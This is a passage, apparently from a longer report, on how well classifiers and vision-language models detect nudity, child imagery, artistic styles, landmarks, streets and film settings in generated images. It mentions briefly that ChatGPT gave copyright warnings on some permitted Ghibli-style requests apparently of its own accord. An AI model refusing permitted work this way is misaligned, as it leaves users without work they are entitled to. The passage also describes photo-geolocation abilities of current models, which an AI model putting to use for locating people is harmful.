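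Sometimes the evidence needed to judge an image is outside the image. In August 2022, *The New York Times* reported on a father in San Francisco who had photographed his toddler's swollen groin because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video consultation. His phone copied the photographs to Google's servers. They were new, so they could not match the hash of any known illegal image, but a classifier flagged them. Google closed his account and reported him. The police investigated and found that he had committed no crime, but Google refused to restore the account. The classifier may have described the photographs accurately, but they were innocent because he took them for a doctor's appointment, which an image classifier could not detect.

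An image also doesn't show whether the person in it consented. In January 2026, users of the social network X were asking Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs or put them in bikinis. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) cites an estimate that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, including 23,000 of children. A detector for exposed body parts would let many of these pictures through, because women in bikinis also appear in ordinary holiday photographs. The number of images is weak evidence of how hard they are to detect, because xAI had allowed such edits. It restricted them after several governments protested.

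Cui and colleagues studied similar pictures on 4chan and found that software for recognising AI-made images often missed them. After an undressing edit, the face and background still come from a real photograph, and only the part covered by clothes is artificial. A general detector found 13,539 AI-made sexual images. A second detector, which the researchers trained specifically on undressing edits, found another 2,363 among the pictures the first had classified as real. The second detector made no mistakes on its validation set, but the researchers had only 206 pictures for training and validation together, so its true error rate is uncertain.

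The company that runs the generator can detect an edit that undresses someone more easily than the forum where the picture is posted. It has the original photograph and the user's instruction, so it can check whether the person is wearing less after the edit. It still cannot tell whether that person agreed, so the only safe rule may be to refuse all such edits of real people.

Nudity in art is hard to classify because operators and researchers disagree about what they want to find. Qu and colleagues call it an open question whether unsafe content remains unsafe in a painting, but they decided to count it as unsafe. One of the policies in *SafeVision* treats paintings, sculptures and other art showing an exposed person as normal. A filter that passed an oil painting of a nude would therefore be wrong in one test and right in the other. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026),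 a study based on the social network Bluesky, has separate rules for pornography, sexually suggestive pictures, suggestive cartoons and nudity without sexual intent, which includes artistic nudity. The body may look the same under all of these rules, so the model has to infer the intent from the pose and the setting.

Writing an exception into the policy does not ensure that a model will follow it. Ant Group's researchers tested models on pictures and texts that were normally forbidden but allowed under the current rules. The most careful version of SingGuard gave the right answer 72% of the time. When new rules prohibited something that was normally allowed, it was right only 57% of the time.

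Detecting age matters most, because sexual pictures of children are illegal almost everywhere. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 automatic methods for finding children in collections of captioned pictures. They wanted to remove pictures of children from training data, but an output filter faces much the same task. The best method found 94% of the pictures with children, which would still leave millions undetected in a collection of billions.

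They define a child as any depiction of a human under 18, including drawings and pictures that show only part of the body. This is clearer than "sexually explicit conduct", which they considered too hard to define for a reliable filter. But people just under and just over 18 can look the same. An investigator could look up the date of birth of someone in a photograph, but a generated person has only an apparent age, so if one rater thinks she is 17 and another thinks she is 19, no record can show who is right.

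### How disagreement limits the score

When people disagree about the right label, even a perfect detector will appear to make mistakes. Suppose everyone agrees about 70 of 100 pictures and opinion is evenly divided on the other 30. If one person labels all 100, the best possible detector will match the labels on the 70 clear pictures and about half of the disputed ones, so its measured accuracy will be about 85%. A majority vote among three raters would not help, because on the disputed pictures it would be as unpredictable as one person's label.

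A few disputed labels can lower recall much more when the target is rare. Suppose most people would call 100 of 1,000 pictures hateful, the person who labels them disagrees with the majority 5% of the time, and the detector always agrees with the majority.

| | Labelled hateful | Labelled harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the detector | 95 | 5 |
| Not flagged | 45 | 855 |

The detector's precision is 95%, but its measured recall is only 68% because it appears to miss 45 of the 140 pictures labeled hateful. Its F1 is 0.79, and a real detector with that score might seem to need a lot of improvement.

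Giakoumoglou and colleagues found that raters agreed more about sexual content and violence than about stereotypes and hate. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.85 for both sexual content and violence, 0.80 for self-harm, 0.62 for stereotypes and 0.61 for hate. One picture that divided the raters showed a rally with British flags. The flags are not hateful in themselves, but some raters may have taken the rally for an anti-immigrant march. All eight raters had a Greek cultural background, and a more varied group might have disagreed more.

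For UnsafeBench, kappa was only 0.47 across all categories. Given how common each label was, this implies that two raters chose the same label for roughly two thirds of the pictures. Some of the disagreement was about which pictures were unusable, so it does not directly set a limit on F1. Still, a model without information about these particular raters is unlikely to come close to a perfect score.

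A model can get past this limit by learning how the raters label pictures. Qu and colleagues trained a version of LLaVA on 80% of the UnsafeBench pictures and tested it on the rest. Its F1 was 0.84, compared with 0.72 for GPT-4V. On five collections labelled by other people, the two models scored 0.84 and 0.83 respectively. A simpler classifier scored 0.86 on the UnsafeBench pictures but only 0.75 on the other collections.

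## Artistic styles

A filter can recognise Pikachu by its red cheeks and nudity by an exposed body part, but no single part of a painting is enough to identify the style of Claude Monet. Although his haystacks, bridges and water lilies have little in common as objects, they share a way of handling colour, light and paint. For practical purposes, an artist's style is whatever stays the same across their works when the subject changes.

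In *Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models*, Somepalli, Gupta and colleagues (2024) define style in much the same way, as the overall characteristics of an image that people identify with an artist or movement, including colour, brushwork, composition and perspective. To make this testable, they count any two works by the same artist as a match in style. This rule is convenient but crude, because it would count Picasso's blue portraits of the early 1900s and his cubist still lifes as the same style, but would not match a perfect forgery of a Monet with a real one.

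### Many weak clues

Style is a diffuse target, present by degree across the whole picture in many weak clues such as bluish shadows or soft edges. A detector that combined 100 independent clues, each with a separation (d′) of only 0.2, would reach a d′ of 2 and catch about 37% of true instances at a 1% false-positive rate. Pikachu's four strong clues gave 95% in the earlier example. The clues of a real style also overlap, which lowers the combined d′. For example, a painter who learned blue shadows from the Impressionists probably learned soft edges from them too.

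A generated picture can also blend several artists' styles. *Identifying Prompted Artist Names from Generated Images* (Su, Shechtman and colleagues, 2025) found that in a random sample of 10,000 user prompts to the image generator Midjourney, 14.7% named one artist and 10.8% named several. When Somepalli and colleagues asked for paintings in the style of two artists, the result usually looked more like the artist whom the generator imitated better when given that name alone, whichever name came first. The designers of a filter then have to decide whether a picture that is mostly Picasso and slightly Klimt counts as an imitation of Klimt.

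An artist's style can be hard to separate from their subjects. Somepalli and colleagues compared how well Stable Diffusion imitated painters in general and when the picture had to show a dog. Dog pictures imitating painters of varied subjects, such as Picasso, tended to keep the painter's style. Those imitating Antoine Blanchard, who mostly painted Paris streets, lost much more of his style, so the streets may be part of what makes a picture look like his work.

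### Training a network to recognise style

The copy detector SSCD learns to ignore some differences between images, such as blur, that a style detector has to detect. Somepalli and colleagues therefore trained a separate network, Contrastive Style Descriptors (CSD), to give similar embeddings to pictures in similar styles.

Somepalli and colleagues started from CLIP, the OpenAI model behind Stable Diffusion's first filter, and collected 511,921 web pictures whose captions contained at least one of 3,840 style tags, such as an artist, a movement or a medium. Training moves the embeddings of two pictures closer together if they share a tag and farther apart if they don't. The network also learns to treat flipped, rotated or resized versions of a picture as having the same style. They left out blurring and colour changes, since these alter the style.

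CSD was tested on 80,096 works by 1,119 artists from WikiArt, an online art collection. For about a fifth of the works, CSD searched the rest for the most similar one. The match was by the same artist 64.6% of the time, compared with 59.4% for CLIP, 36.0% for SSCD and 0.09% for guessing. In 85.7% of cases, at least one of CSD's ten most similar works was by the same artist.

Most of the errors were confusions between artists of the same movement. CSD repeatedly confused Monet with Alfred Sisley and Gustave Loiseau, who also painted Impressionist landscapes, and Picasso with his fellow cubist Georges Braque. Somepalli and colleagues suspect that the highest achievable accuracy is well below 100%, even for people. In a small survey, they asked 30 untrained volunteers which of four pictures was by the same artist as a fifth. Every network tested except SSCD did better than the volunteers.

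How much it matters if a filter confuses artists with similar styles depends on the policy. A filter for Impressionism can mistake Monet's style for Sisley's and still classify the image correctly, because both were Impressionists. But a filter that protects living artists has to identify the individual, because a living painter may work in the same style as a dead one.

An easier test can produce a much higher score. Castro Elvira, Pineda Rugerio and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Similarity between Artistic and AI Generated Images using Siamese Neural Networks*, report 99.4% accuracy. Their network received a painting, a picture that Stable Diffusion XL had made from that painting, and an unrelated work. It only had to score the derived picture as more similar to the painting than the unrelated work was. Some prompts were written to change the style, for example by turning a soft, dreamy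 picture of a cockatoo into a neon-lit city scene with a cybernetic bird. The test measures whether software can trace a picture back to its source, and a network could pass it without recognising any artist's style.

### Naming the artist in 1.95 million pictures

Su and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University and Adobe, tested whether software could look at a generated picture and identify the artist named in its prompt. They built a dataset of 1.95 million pictures covering 110 artists whose names often appear in prompts. They used 100 artists for both training and testing and kept the other ten for testing only.

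The 500 simple prompts were requests for a picture of something in the style of an artist. The 1,000 complex prompts came from Midjourney users and combined several requests. For example, one was for a zodiac sign as a cat in the style of Alphonse Mucha, but also as a hyper-realistic 3D render. Su and colleagues replaced the artist's name in each prompt with the names on their list, so the same content appeared under many names. This prevented a detector from succeeding just by associating an artist with a subject, such as ships.

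Three of the four generators were open models: Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), the older Stable Diffusion 1.5 and PixArt-Σ. The fourth was Midjourney, whose results are less certain because they rest on only 2,651 pictures from an existing collection.

Su and colleagues compared classifiers trained on the generated pictures with methods, including CSD, that search for similar reference pictures. They report that no method exceeded 91% accuracy. The highest figure in their detailed results for the main test is 84.6%, which CSD achieved on simple prompts with only ten artists to choose from. The table shows results for a classifier choosing from 100 artists, where guessing would be 1% accurate.

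| Generator | Simple prompts | Complex prompts |
|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 76% | 41% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 65% | 40% |
| PixArt-Σ | 42% | 13% |

Su and colleagues tested a network that compares pictures with an average of each artist's work. As they increased the number of training prompts from 150 to 1,350, its accuracy steadily improved on the 100 artists in the training set but hardly changed on ten artists outside it.

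The network became more accurate on a generator's pictures only when its training set included some of them, and even then its accuracy on PixArt-Σ pictures did not rise much. It had apparently learned what particular generators produce when given an artist's name, which is narrower than learning the artist's style. When trained on the artists' real works instead, it named the right artist for 16.5% of SDXL pictures, compared with 43.9% after training on generated pictures.

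These limits are less serious for a company that filters its own generator's output, because the company can produce as many training pictures as it needs. They matter more for a website that accepts uploads from any generator, including ones released after the detector was trained.

### How a long prompt dilutes a style

Su and colleagues measured the effect of an artist's name by generating pictures with and without it, using the same random starting point, and comparing their CLIP embeddings. Identical pictures would have a similarity of 1. The researchers also compared the embeddings of the pictures made with the name to the average embedding of the artist's real works.

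| Generator | With and without the name, simple | With and without the name, complex | Similarity to real works, simple | Similarity to real works, complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 0.571 | 0.738 | 0.570 | 0.476 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.520 | 0.643 | 0.590 | 0.527 |
| PixArt-Σ | 0.632 | 0.816 | 0.522 | 0.441 |

In a complex prompt, an artist's name changes the picture less, and the result is also less like the artist's real work, because the rest of the prompt also shapes the picture and may conflict with the artist's style. For example, a generator cannot fully satisfy requests for both Mucha's flat, decorative outlines and a realistic 3D render.

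Each additional artist's name in a prompt changes the picture less. With simple prompts, SDXL's pictures for one name and two names had a similarity of 0.711, while those for two and three names had a similarity of 0.782. With complex prompts, the figures were 0.811 and 0.866.

CLIP embeddings reflect a picture's subject as well as its style, so some of the lower similarity to real works may come from subjects the artist never painted, such as zodiac cats. But the artist's style does seem to become less visible. The classifier's accuracy on SDXL pictures fell from 76% to 41%, which is hard to attribute to unfamiliar subjects because the classifier had trained on many complex prompts.

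### Did the prompt name any artist?

An operator might want to block every imitation, whichever artist the user named. Su and colleagues therefore also tested whether software could tell pictures made with an artist's name in the prompt from pictures made without one. Four detectors had AUROCs between 0.970 and 0.983 on simple prompts, but between 0.793 and 0.808 on complex ones.

The model of two normal curves gives a rough estimate of how many pictures the detectors would catch at a fixed false-positive rate, which Su and colleagues do not report. An AUROC of 0.98 corresponds to a d′ of about 2.9, so a filter that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless pictures would catch roughly 72% of the pictures made with an artist's name. At an AUROC of 0.80, it would catch about 13%.

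The first estimate is especially uncertain because the test with simple prompts had only 100 pictures from prompts that named an artist and 100 from prompts that didn't, so a 1% false-positive rate would mean a single false alarm. The detectors may also have done well just by telling photographs from paintings, if SDXL draws "a picture of a pear" as a photograph and a pear in the style of a named artist as a painting. A detector that did this would also flag a harmless request for a watercolour. This shortcut would work less well on the complex prompts, since many of them still ask for a particular look after the name is removed.

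"Any artist" is an awkward category, like "any public figure". Pictures in the styles of ten different painters have little in common, so the within-class spread is large. Su and colleagues noticed that the pictures without a name also differed greatly from one another.

### Names that leave no trace

In these tests, a picture counts as an imitation if the prompt named an artist, even if the name had no effect on the picture. Su and colleagues found that artists' names often made little or no difference to the output of two newer open models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1. Most of the pictures were photorealistic with or without the name, so the researchers left both models out of their main tests.

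When Somepalli and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for pictures in the style of Greg Rutkowski, a fantasy painter whose name was popular in prompts, the results looked little like his work and got low similarity scores. They later learned that the model's developers had reportedly left his work out of the training data. The earlier Stable Diffusion 1.4 could imitate him. After inspecting pictures in the styles of 96 artists, Somepalli and colleagues suggested that a CSD similarity below 0.5 means the style is absent and one above 0.8 is strong evidence that it is present. Many pictures score between these values, and there is no natural boundary at which an operator could set the threshold.

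Labels based on the artist names in prompts can also be wrong when a prompt names no artist. Su and colleagues point out that users may be able to get an artist's style from newer models by describing it instead of naming the artist. A test that uses these labels would then count a correct detection of the style as a false alarm.

Generators can also miss a style by being too precise. *A Critical Assessment of Modern Generative Models' Ability to Replicate Artistic Styles* (Asperti, George and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve generators on painting styles from the past five centuries. The pictures were often too sharp for their supposed period, and even with the best models, non-experts took fewer than 30% of them for human work. This is only indirect evidence about filters, because a detector could still recognise a picture as an imitation of Monet even if its edges are too crisp to fool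 a person.

### Most artists have a recognisable style

Software can detect artistic style to some extent. In *Rethinking Artistic Copyright Infringements in the Era of Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Moayeri, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) argue that an artist must have a distinctive style if software can consistently tell their work from that of hundreds of others. Their tool, ArtSavant, looks for that style in real and generated pictures. They compared 372 artists with at least 100 works each on WikiArt, about 91,000 works in total.

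ArtSavant's first method, DeepMatch, is a small classifier that uses CLIP embeddings of whole pictures. It identified the correct artist for 72.8% of works not used in training. Moayeri and colleagues counted an artist as recognisable if DeepMatch correctly attributed at least half of that artist's works, and 89.3% of the artists met this threshold. The rest usually had a style close to another artist's. For example, DeepMatch could not reliably distinguish the American painter Andrew Wyeth from his son Jamie.

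Judging a whole set of pictures is easier than judging one. If a classifier recognises 60% of an artist's pictures and its errors are independent, it has an 87% chance of recognising at least half of a set of 20. An artist who suspects that a generator is imitating their work can collect such a set. An output filter normally has to classify each picture as it appears, so the 72.8% figure is more relevant there, but even that was measured on real art rather than generated pictures.

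The second method, TagMatch, shows the basis for its answer. CLIP checks each picture against 260 descriptions in 16 groups, such as colours, brushwork and cultural influences. TagMatch then looks for combinations that recur in one artist's work and are rare elsewhere. About 40% of the artists often used simple colours, for instance, but only 15% often combined them with an Impressionist style. As the combinations get longer, they eventually fit just one artist. Given a set of works, TagMatch named the right artist 61.6% of the time, and the right artist was among its top five 82.5% of the time.

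The descriptions are partly a matter of opinion. Moayeri and colleagues showed 1,000 pictures, each with one of its tags, to three people. At least two of the three rejected the tag for only 17% of the pictures, but all three gave the same answer for just 51%.

To measure how often generators copy styles, Moayeri and colleagues prompted three of them with painting titles and the painters' names. On average, DeepMatch recognised the styles of 20.2% of the 372 artists in at least half of the pictures, which the researchers describe as putting these artists at risk of style copying. They included Van Gogh, Monet and Renoir, but also Jacek Yerka, a less famous living painter. With prompts for ordinary objects, such as a bottle in a forest in the style of Jeff Koons, the share fell to 8%. The original figure may therefore be higher partly because the titles led the generators to the artists' usual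 subjects.

The other 80% of artists are not necessarily safe. In a small check, human judges found that some of the unrecognised pictures did not match the artist's style, and that others matched a similar artist's style at least as well. The overall recognition rates also changed when Moayeri and colleagues tried other classifiers, although the same artists tended to score high or low.

Su and colleagues used three generators as released, all of which are now old. They did not test models that users had customised to imitate a particular artist. Sobel (2024), in *Elements of Style*, an article on copyright law, describes one such model. A Reddit user trained Stable Diffusion further on 32 illustrations by Hollie Mengert, who works in animation, and the resulting model drew new scenes that clearly resembled her work.

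DeepMatch does not usually attribute most of an artist's works to a similar artist, even when it has not been trained on the artist who made them. For each artist, Moayeri and colleagues found a second artist whose works DeepMatch most often confused with the first's, removed the second artist from the training data, and checked how the classifier now labeled the second artist's works. It attributed at least half of them to the first artist in only three cases. Wherever DeepMatch had flagged a generator for copying an artist, the generated pictures matched that artist more strongly than the second artist's works did.

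### Why stylistic similarity is hard to judge

A detector can measure how similar two styles are, but someone still has to decide how much similarity is too much. Moayeri and colleagues start from the common view that US copyright law does not protect artistic style. Sobel considers this misleading, because "style" can mean a whole genre, one artist's manner or the features of a single work. Nobody can own a genre such as Impressionism, but copyright may protect a particular combination of artistic choices even if anyone is free to use each choice on its own.

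US courts generally decide whether one work unlawfully copies another by asking which specific elements the works share, which experts may help to list, and whether an ordinary viewer would find the works similar as a whole. Sobel argues that these questions tend to have opposite answers when the similarity is one of style. The shared colours, brushstrokes and angles can all be techniques that anyone may use, while the overall resemblance may be strong but hard to explain. Judges have also said that they find pictures harder to break down into elements than books or films, which they can discuss in terms of plot, characters and dialogue.

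ArtSavant uses DeepMatch to assess the overall impression and TagMatch to list the shared elements. DeepMatch is more accurate, but it provides no explanation that could be given to a court or a blocked user.

Sobel's main example of a court giving weight to style is *Steinberg v. Columbia Pictures* (1987). Saul Steinberg's cover for *The New Yorker* showed Manhattan filling the foreground and the rest of the world shrinking into the distance. Columbia imitated it in a film poster that showed the city from the opposite direction, with different landmarks. The court ruled for Steinberg and pointed to the two works' "striking stylistic relationship", including the sketchy drawing, the lettering and the treatment of the horizon.

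The case shows that style can count, but not that style alone is enough, because the court also mentioned that both pictures showed a view across the edge of Manhattan and a river to the world beyond. A generated picture of a kitchen in Steinberg's line and lettering would be a harder case. The court compared two finished pictures at length, while an output filter would need a general rule it could apply to any subject within seconds.

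### Studio Ghibli and the living-artist rule

OpenAI had to draw such a line in March 2025, when it added a new image generator to ChatGPT. Users immediately began turning photographs into scenes resembling the films of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company behind *Spirited Away*. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, switched to a profile picture in the same style.

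In its *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025), published at launch, OpenAI said it had added a refusal for requests "in the style of a living artist". The company told reporters that it still permitted "broader studio styles" and praised the fan art people had made with them, although eWeek interpreted the refusal as the end of the trend in *OpenAI Halts Studio Ghibli-Style Images Trend*.

The distinction is easy to apply to names but very hard to apply to pictures. Hayao Miyazaki, Ghibli's co-founder and best-known director, was 84 at the time. The ban would cover a request for his style but not one for the studio's style, although both could produce the same picture of a meadow and a round-faced child. Even a perfect style detector could not identify which request had produced the picture. The rule also depends on whether the artist is alive, which the picture does not show.

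ChatGPT's refusals during the episode did not reliably reflect OpenAI's policy. The Decoder's *OpenAI blocks artist names in image prompts but allows studio styles* describes tests in which ChatGPT fulfilled some requests for Ghibli-style pictures and answered others with a copyright warning. The outlet suggested that the warnings came from the language model's own behaviour rather than a deliberate restriction.

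OpenAI still treats changing a picture's style as an ordinary use of its product, and in September 2026 it listed this among the features of ChatGPT Images 2.5. The check on the text of the request is the most useful of OpenAI's safety checks for a rule about living artists, because it can compare a name with a list. But if a user uploads an illustration and asks for a new scene in the same style, the text may not contain a name, and OpenAI would then have to recognise the artist from the pictures.

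## Places and settings

Detecting a location is a different task for landmarks, ordinary places and fictional settings. A landmark such as the Eiffel Tower is a single object that looks much the same in every photograph. An ordinary street in Lisbon resembles thousands of other streets, so a filter has to infer the city from clues such as signs and paving. A fictional setting, such as the corridor of a spaceship in a film, exists only as a set or a computer model, and other films have similar sets.

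### Landmarks and their neighbours

*Tanawpamana* (De Leon, Ouchi and Sakti, 2026) tested seven VLMs on 499 heritage sites in the Philippines, including churches, bridges, forts and monuments. In half of the recognition questions, the model saw a photograph and chose the site's name from four options. In the other half, it received a name and chose from four photographs. In the easy version, the wrong options came from other categories, so a church might appear with a bridge, a fort and an old house. In the hard version, they came from the same category, so a church would appear with three other churches.

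The models scored 90.0% to 99.2% on the easy version and 58.5% to 92.9% on the hard one, where guessing would score 25%. The table uses the two-normal-curve model to estimate d′ and the recall of a filter that wrongly flags 1% of such alternatives.

| Result | Accuracy with four options | Approximate d′ | Recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, lowest score | 90.0% | 2.5 | 55% |
| Easy, highest score | 99.2% | 3.9 | 94% |
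| Hard, lowest score | 58.5% | 1.1 | 11% |
| Hard, highest score | 92.9% | 2.7 | 64% |

Both versions used the same sites and photographs, except that De Leon and colleagues left 18 miscellaneous sites out of the hard one. Only the alternatives changed, so the extra difficulty came entirely from them. The researchers examined the mistakes of the best model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found that it relied on building style in both versions. Style distinguishes a church from a bridge, but often not one church from another.

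On the hard questions, the models recognised sites with the highest heritage designations less reliably than other sites, averaging 61.9% compared with 74.1%. About half of this gap arose because 44% of the highly designated sites were religious buildings, for which the models averaged 55%.

Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 92.9% on the hard version, while the next best model reached 69.4%, so detailed knowledge of the buildings can overcome much of the problem. But most of the photographs came from Wikimedia Commons, and some may have been in the models' training data, whereas a generator would produce a new view. The models also chose from four options that included the correct one, while a filter has to allow for every other church in the country and for churches that do not exist.

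De Leon and colleagues asked models which part of the Philippines each site was in, once with its name and once with its photograph. Every model did worse with the photograph, by between 7.6 and 24.0 percentage points. A prompt filter that checks for the name of a church therefore has an advantage over an output filter that has only an image of the building.

### Ordinary streets

Current models usually identify the country of an ordinary place but seldom the street. *GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) let 23 vision-language models explore Google Street View by turning, zooming and moving the camera. Its place-naming questions excluded starting views with famous landmarks. The five models that were best at naming places identified the country in 81.5% to 88.9% of cases and the street in 27.3% to 45.5%, which is three to five of only eleven street questions. Across all levels,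 from street to country, the best models named 62.5% of places correctly.

Some of the lower scores in this test have little to do with recognition. Mao and colleagues asked models for coordinates in rounds from the world championship of GeoGuessr, a game in which players guess locations from Street View. In 45.7% of attempts, the model scored zero, mostly because it gave no answer or ran out of steps. The strongest model at this task, Claude Opus 4.8, averaged 4,352 points out of 5,000, compared with 4,770 for the better of the two finalists in each round. Its average rose to 4,646 when it could turn to look in every direction but not move from its starting point. This is encouraging for filters, which cannot move around inside a generated picture, although they cannot turn to see more of the scene either.

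The best average on an earlier test, EarthWhere, was 56.3% (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Where on Earth?*). That test combined multiple-choice questions about countries with harder questions about streets and coordinates, so its average is not directly comparable with the newer 62.5%, and the difference does not show how much models improved.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *GeoContext*, gave five models a true but imprecise hint with each photograph, such as "I took this near" followed by a place up to 6 km away. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash placed the photograph within 1 km of the right spot in 52.6% and 51.2% of trials, and the other three models did so in 25% to 33%.

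The results differed greatly between sites. At 65 of the 109 sites, fewer than half of the models' answers without a hint were within 1 km of the true location. When the models received a hint up to 3 km from the true site, their typical answer was exactly as far away as the hint, as it would be if they simply repeated it. The same could happen with a VLM that checks generated pictures and can read the user's request. If the request mentions Montmartre and the picture shows an unremarkable European street, the VLM may report Montmartre because it read the name in the request.

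Zhang and Wang's second task is closer to what a filter does. They named a place and asked the model whether the photograph came from within 150 metres of it. In some trials the named place was farther away. The table shows how well the answers separated true claims from false ones, first for all five models together and then for the best model. The last column estimates the best model's recall, and the bottom row is calculated from its error rates on photographs from another continent.

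| Distance of the false claim | d′, all models | d′, Gemini 3.6 Flash | Gemini's recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150–300 m | 0.33 | 0.68 | 5% |
| 300–700 m | 0.65 | 1.61 | 24% |
| 0.7–1.5 km | 0.87 | 2.16 | 43% |
| 3–6 km | 1.20 | 2.36 | 51% |
| Another continent | about 2.2 | about 3.3 | about 83% |

As with the churches, the result depends on what the filter has to reject. A filter for one street would have to reject the next street, which every model did poorly. A filter for a whole district could count the next street as a correct match, so the lower rows are more relevant to it. Even in those rows, the best model would miss about half of the true instances if the operator allowed a false-alarm rate of only 1% on other parts of the same city.

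The models also differed in how readily they agreed with a claim. Gemini 3.6 Flash accepted 93.5% of true claims and 35.1% of false ones, while Claude Opus 5 accepted 47.2% and 13.1%. An operator could not easily use the models' stated confidence to correct this, because 83.8% of all wrong acceptances came with a confidence of at least 0.8. Claude Opus 5 was the exception, with less than 10% of its wrong acceptances at that level.

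### Which clues identify a place

Written words appear to be the most useful clue to where a photograph was taken. Grainge, Waheed and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models*, compared 25 models on several collections of photographs. The best model, GPT-4.1, placed 61% of pictures resembling social media posts within 1 km of their true location. About 85% of the pictures in that collection contained text. On street views from around the world, it placed only 11.6% within 100 km. The collections differ in other ways, including how many rural and non-Western places they contain, so text cannot explain the whole gap.

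Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *From Pixels to Places*, looked for features associated with correct answers. Ten models generally did better on cities, outdoor scenes, street-level views and pictures with a landmark, and worse on rural, natural and indoor scenes. OpenAI's o3 often used words such as "sign", "road", "lane" and "traffic light" in its explanations. The colour of a road marking can help, because centre lines are yellow in the United States and usually white in Europe. The explanations mentioned vegetation, climate and terrain less often, although Mao and colleagues list plants and soil among the natural clues to a location. A model's explanation is weak evidence of what influenced its answer, and the scene descriptions also came from the models themselves.

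Examining a picture more closely does not help a model locate it when the picture has few clues. Zhang and Wang had three models fill in a checklist covering infrastructure, vegetation, architecture, writing and terrain before answering. The models completed the checklist, but their accuracy did not change at the sites that were hard to place, and the small gain at the other sites could easily have been due to chance.

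Clues often identify a place only in combination. Suppose a photograph shows a shop sign in Portuguese and cars driving on the left. The sign suggests Portugal or Brazil, but people drive on the right in both. People drive on the left in dozens of countries, but few of those use Portuguese. Together, the two clues point to Mozambique or a handful of smaller places. To account for such combinations, Qian and colleagues asked a model how good an answer each possible set of clues would allow. They then weighted each clue by how much it improved the answer, on average, when added to other clues.

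This reasoning assumes that all the clues come from the same place, which is true of a photograph but may not be true of a generated image. A user might request a street in Lisbon and receive a picture with Portuguese signs, British road markings and cars on the left. A detector that reasons well could answer Mozambique, where signs are in Portuguese and traffic drives on the left. The user would call it Lisbon, and a resident of Lisbon might not recognise it as either place. The picture has no real location to look up, so a tester has to decide whether the prompt, the clues or the opinion of viewers determines the right answer.

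A single wrong clue can also outweigh the rest. Zhang and Wang cite SIGNPOST-Bench, a test in which false place names inserted into pictures moved the models' answers by hundreds of kilometres. A generated sign reading "Lisboa" could make a filter for Lisbon flag a street that otherwise looks Japanese, while a misspelled sign could remove the best clue from an otherwise convincing picture of Lisbon. The street tests described here all used photographs, so they do not show how often either error happens with generated places.

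### A spaceship corridor without its crew

*Star Wars* (1977) opens aboard a rebel spaceship, where stormtroopers burst into a white corridor and Darth Vader follows them. Many people would recognise a still from this scene at once. One can find out how much the corridor itself contributes to this recognition by listing what identifies the scene and then removing the characters and any writing.

| Part of the scene | After the removal | Found in a generic spaceship set? |
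|---|---|---|
| Darth Vader, the stormtroopers and the droids | Gone | No |
| Titles, logos and insignia | Gone | No |
| White walls made of panels | Still there | Yes |
| Built-in lights | Still there | Yes |
| A door at the end of the corridor | Still there | Yes |
| The exact shape, spacing and order of the panels | Still there | No |

Only the feature in the last row separates this corridor from other white spaceship corridors, such as one inspired by *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and it is also the feature a generator is most likely to change. A new picture might have wider panels or a different door and still remind a fan of the film, so a filter that required the exact arrangement would miss it. Flagging every white panelled corridor would catch the picture, but would also flag a large share of original science fiction. If the arrangement of the panels separated the film's corridor from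 generic ones by d′ = 1, a filter that wrongly flagged 1% of generic corridors would catch only about 9% of pictures of the film's corridor.

Some sets are easier to detect because they have a distinctive feature. The hotel in *The Shining* has a carpet with a bold pattern of orange, brown and red hexagons, which identifies it much as Pikachu's tail identifies Pikachu. If the picture doesn't show the floor, however, the corridor may look like one in an ordinary hotel.

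Copyright law adds a further difficulty because it generally leaves the standard elements of a genre free for anyone to use. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* describes a system with a separate step for judging how far two texts share such elements, and gives "medieval fantasy kingdom with castles and dragons" as an example of a standard setting. White walls and sliding doors are probably standard elements of space films. A filter should therefore often ignore the features that would make a type of setting easy to detect.

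### Recognising a film from its background

A study of film stills provides the closest available evidence on whether models can recognise fictional settings. *DIS-CO* (Duarte, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) investigated which films VLMs had trained on, using 140 frames from each of 100 films. For each film, 100 frames usually showed important characters, and the other 40 were "neutral" shots of landscapes, objects or minor characters.

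GPT-4o, a fairly old OpenAI model, correctly named the film for 33.8% of neutral frames from films it could have trained on, compared with 0.2% for films released after its training. The 33.8% fell to 22.6% when frames that were identifiable from a written description alone were excluded. Ten people who were shown a selection of frames named the film for 19.0% of neutral frames if they had seen it and 2.3% if they had not.

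Models and people can therefore identify a film from a background alone, but usually they can't. The 33.8% may also overstate how well a filter would do. The neutral frames included minor characters and objects, and most of the films were box-office hits, which the models recognised more often than less successful films. The frames also came directly from the films, so GPT-4o may have remembered those images. A generated view of the same set from a new angle would be harder to recognise.

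A video filter would have the advantage of examining many frames. When Duarte and colleagues raised the number of frames per question from one to four, the models identified more films. Several views of a corridor might show a detail missing from a single view, if the generator draws the same corridor in every frame.

Training a model on a particular film does not ensure that it learns the film's settings. Duarte and colleagues trained a small vision-language model to answer "Copyrighted Content" when it saw frames from the animated film *Moana*, then showed it neutral frames from other films. It gave the same answer for 62.5% of frames from *The Lion King* and 45.0% from *Frozen*, but for only 5% from *La La Land* and 2% from *Baywatch*, which are not animated. The researchers welcomed this result because they wanted the model to stop revealing which films it knew. In a filter for *Moana*,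 it would mean that the model had learned to recognise something closer to animation in general than to the film's islands and villages.

### No separate score for settings

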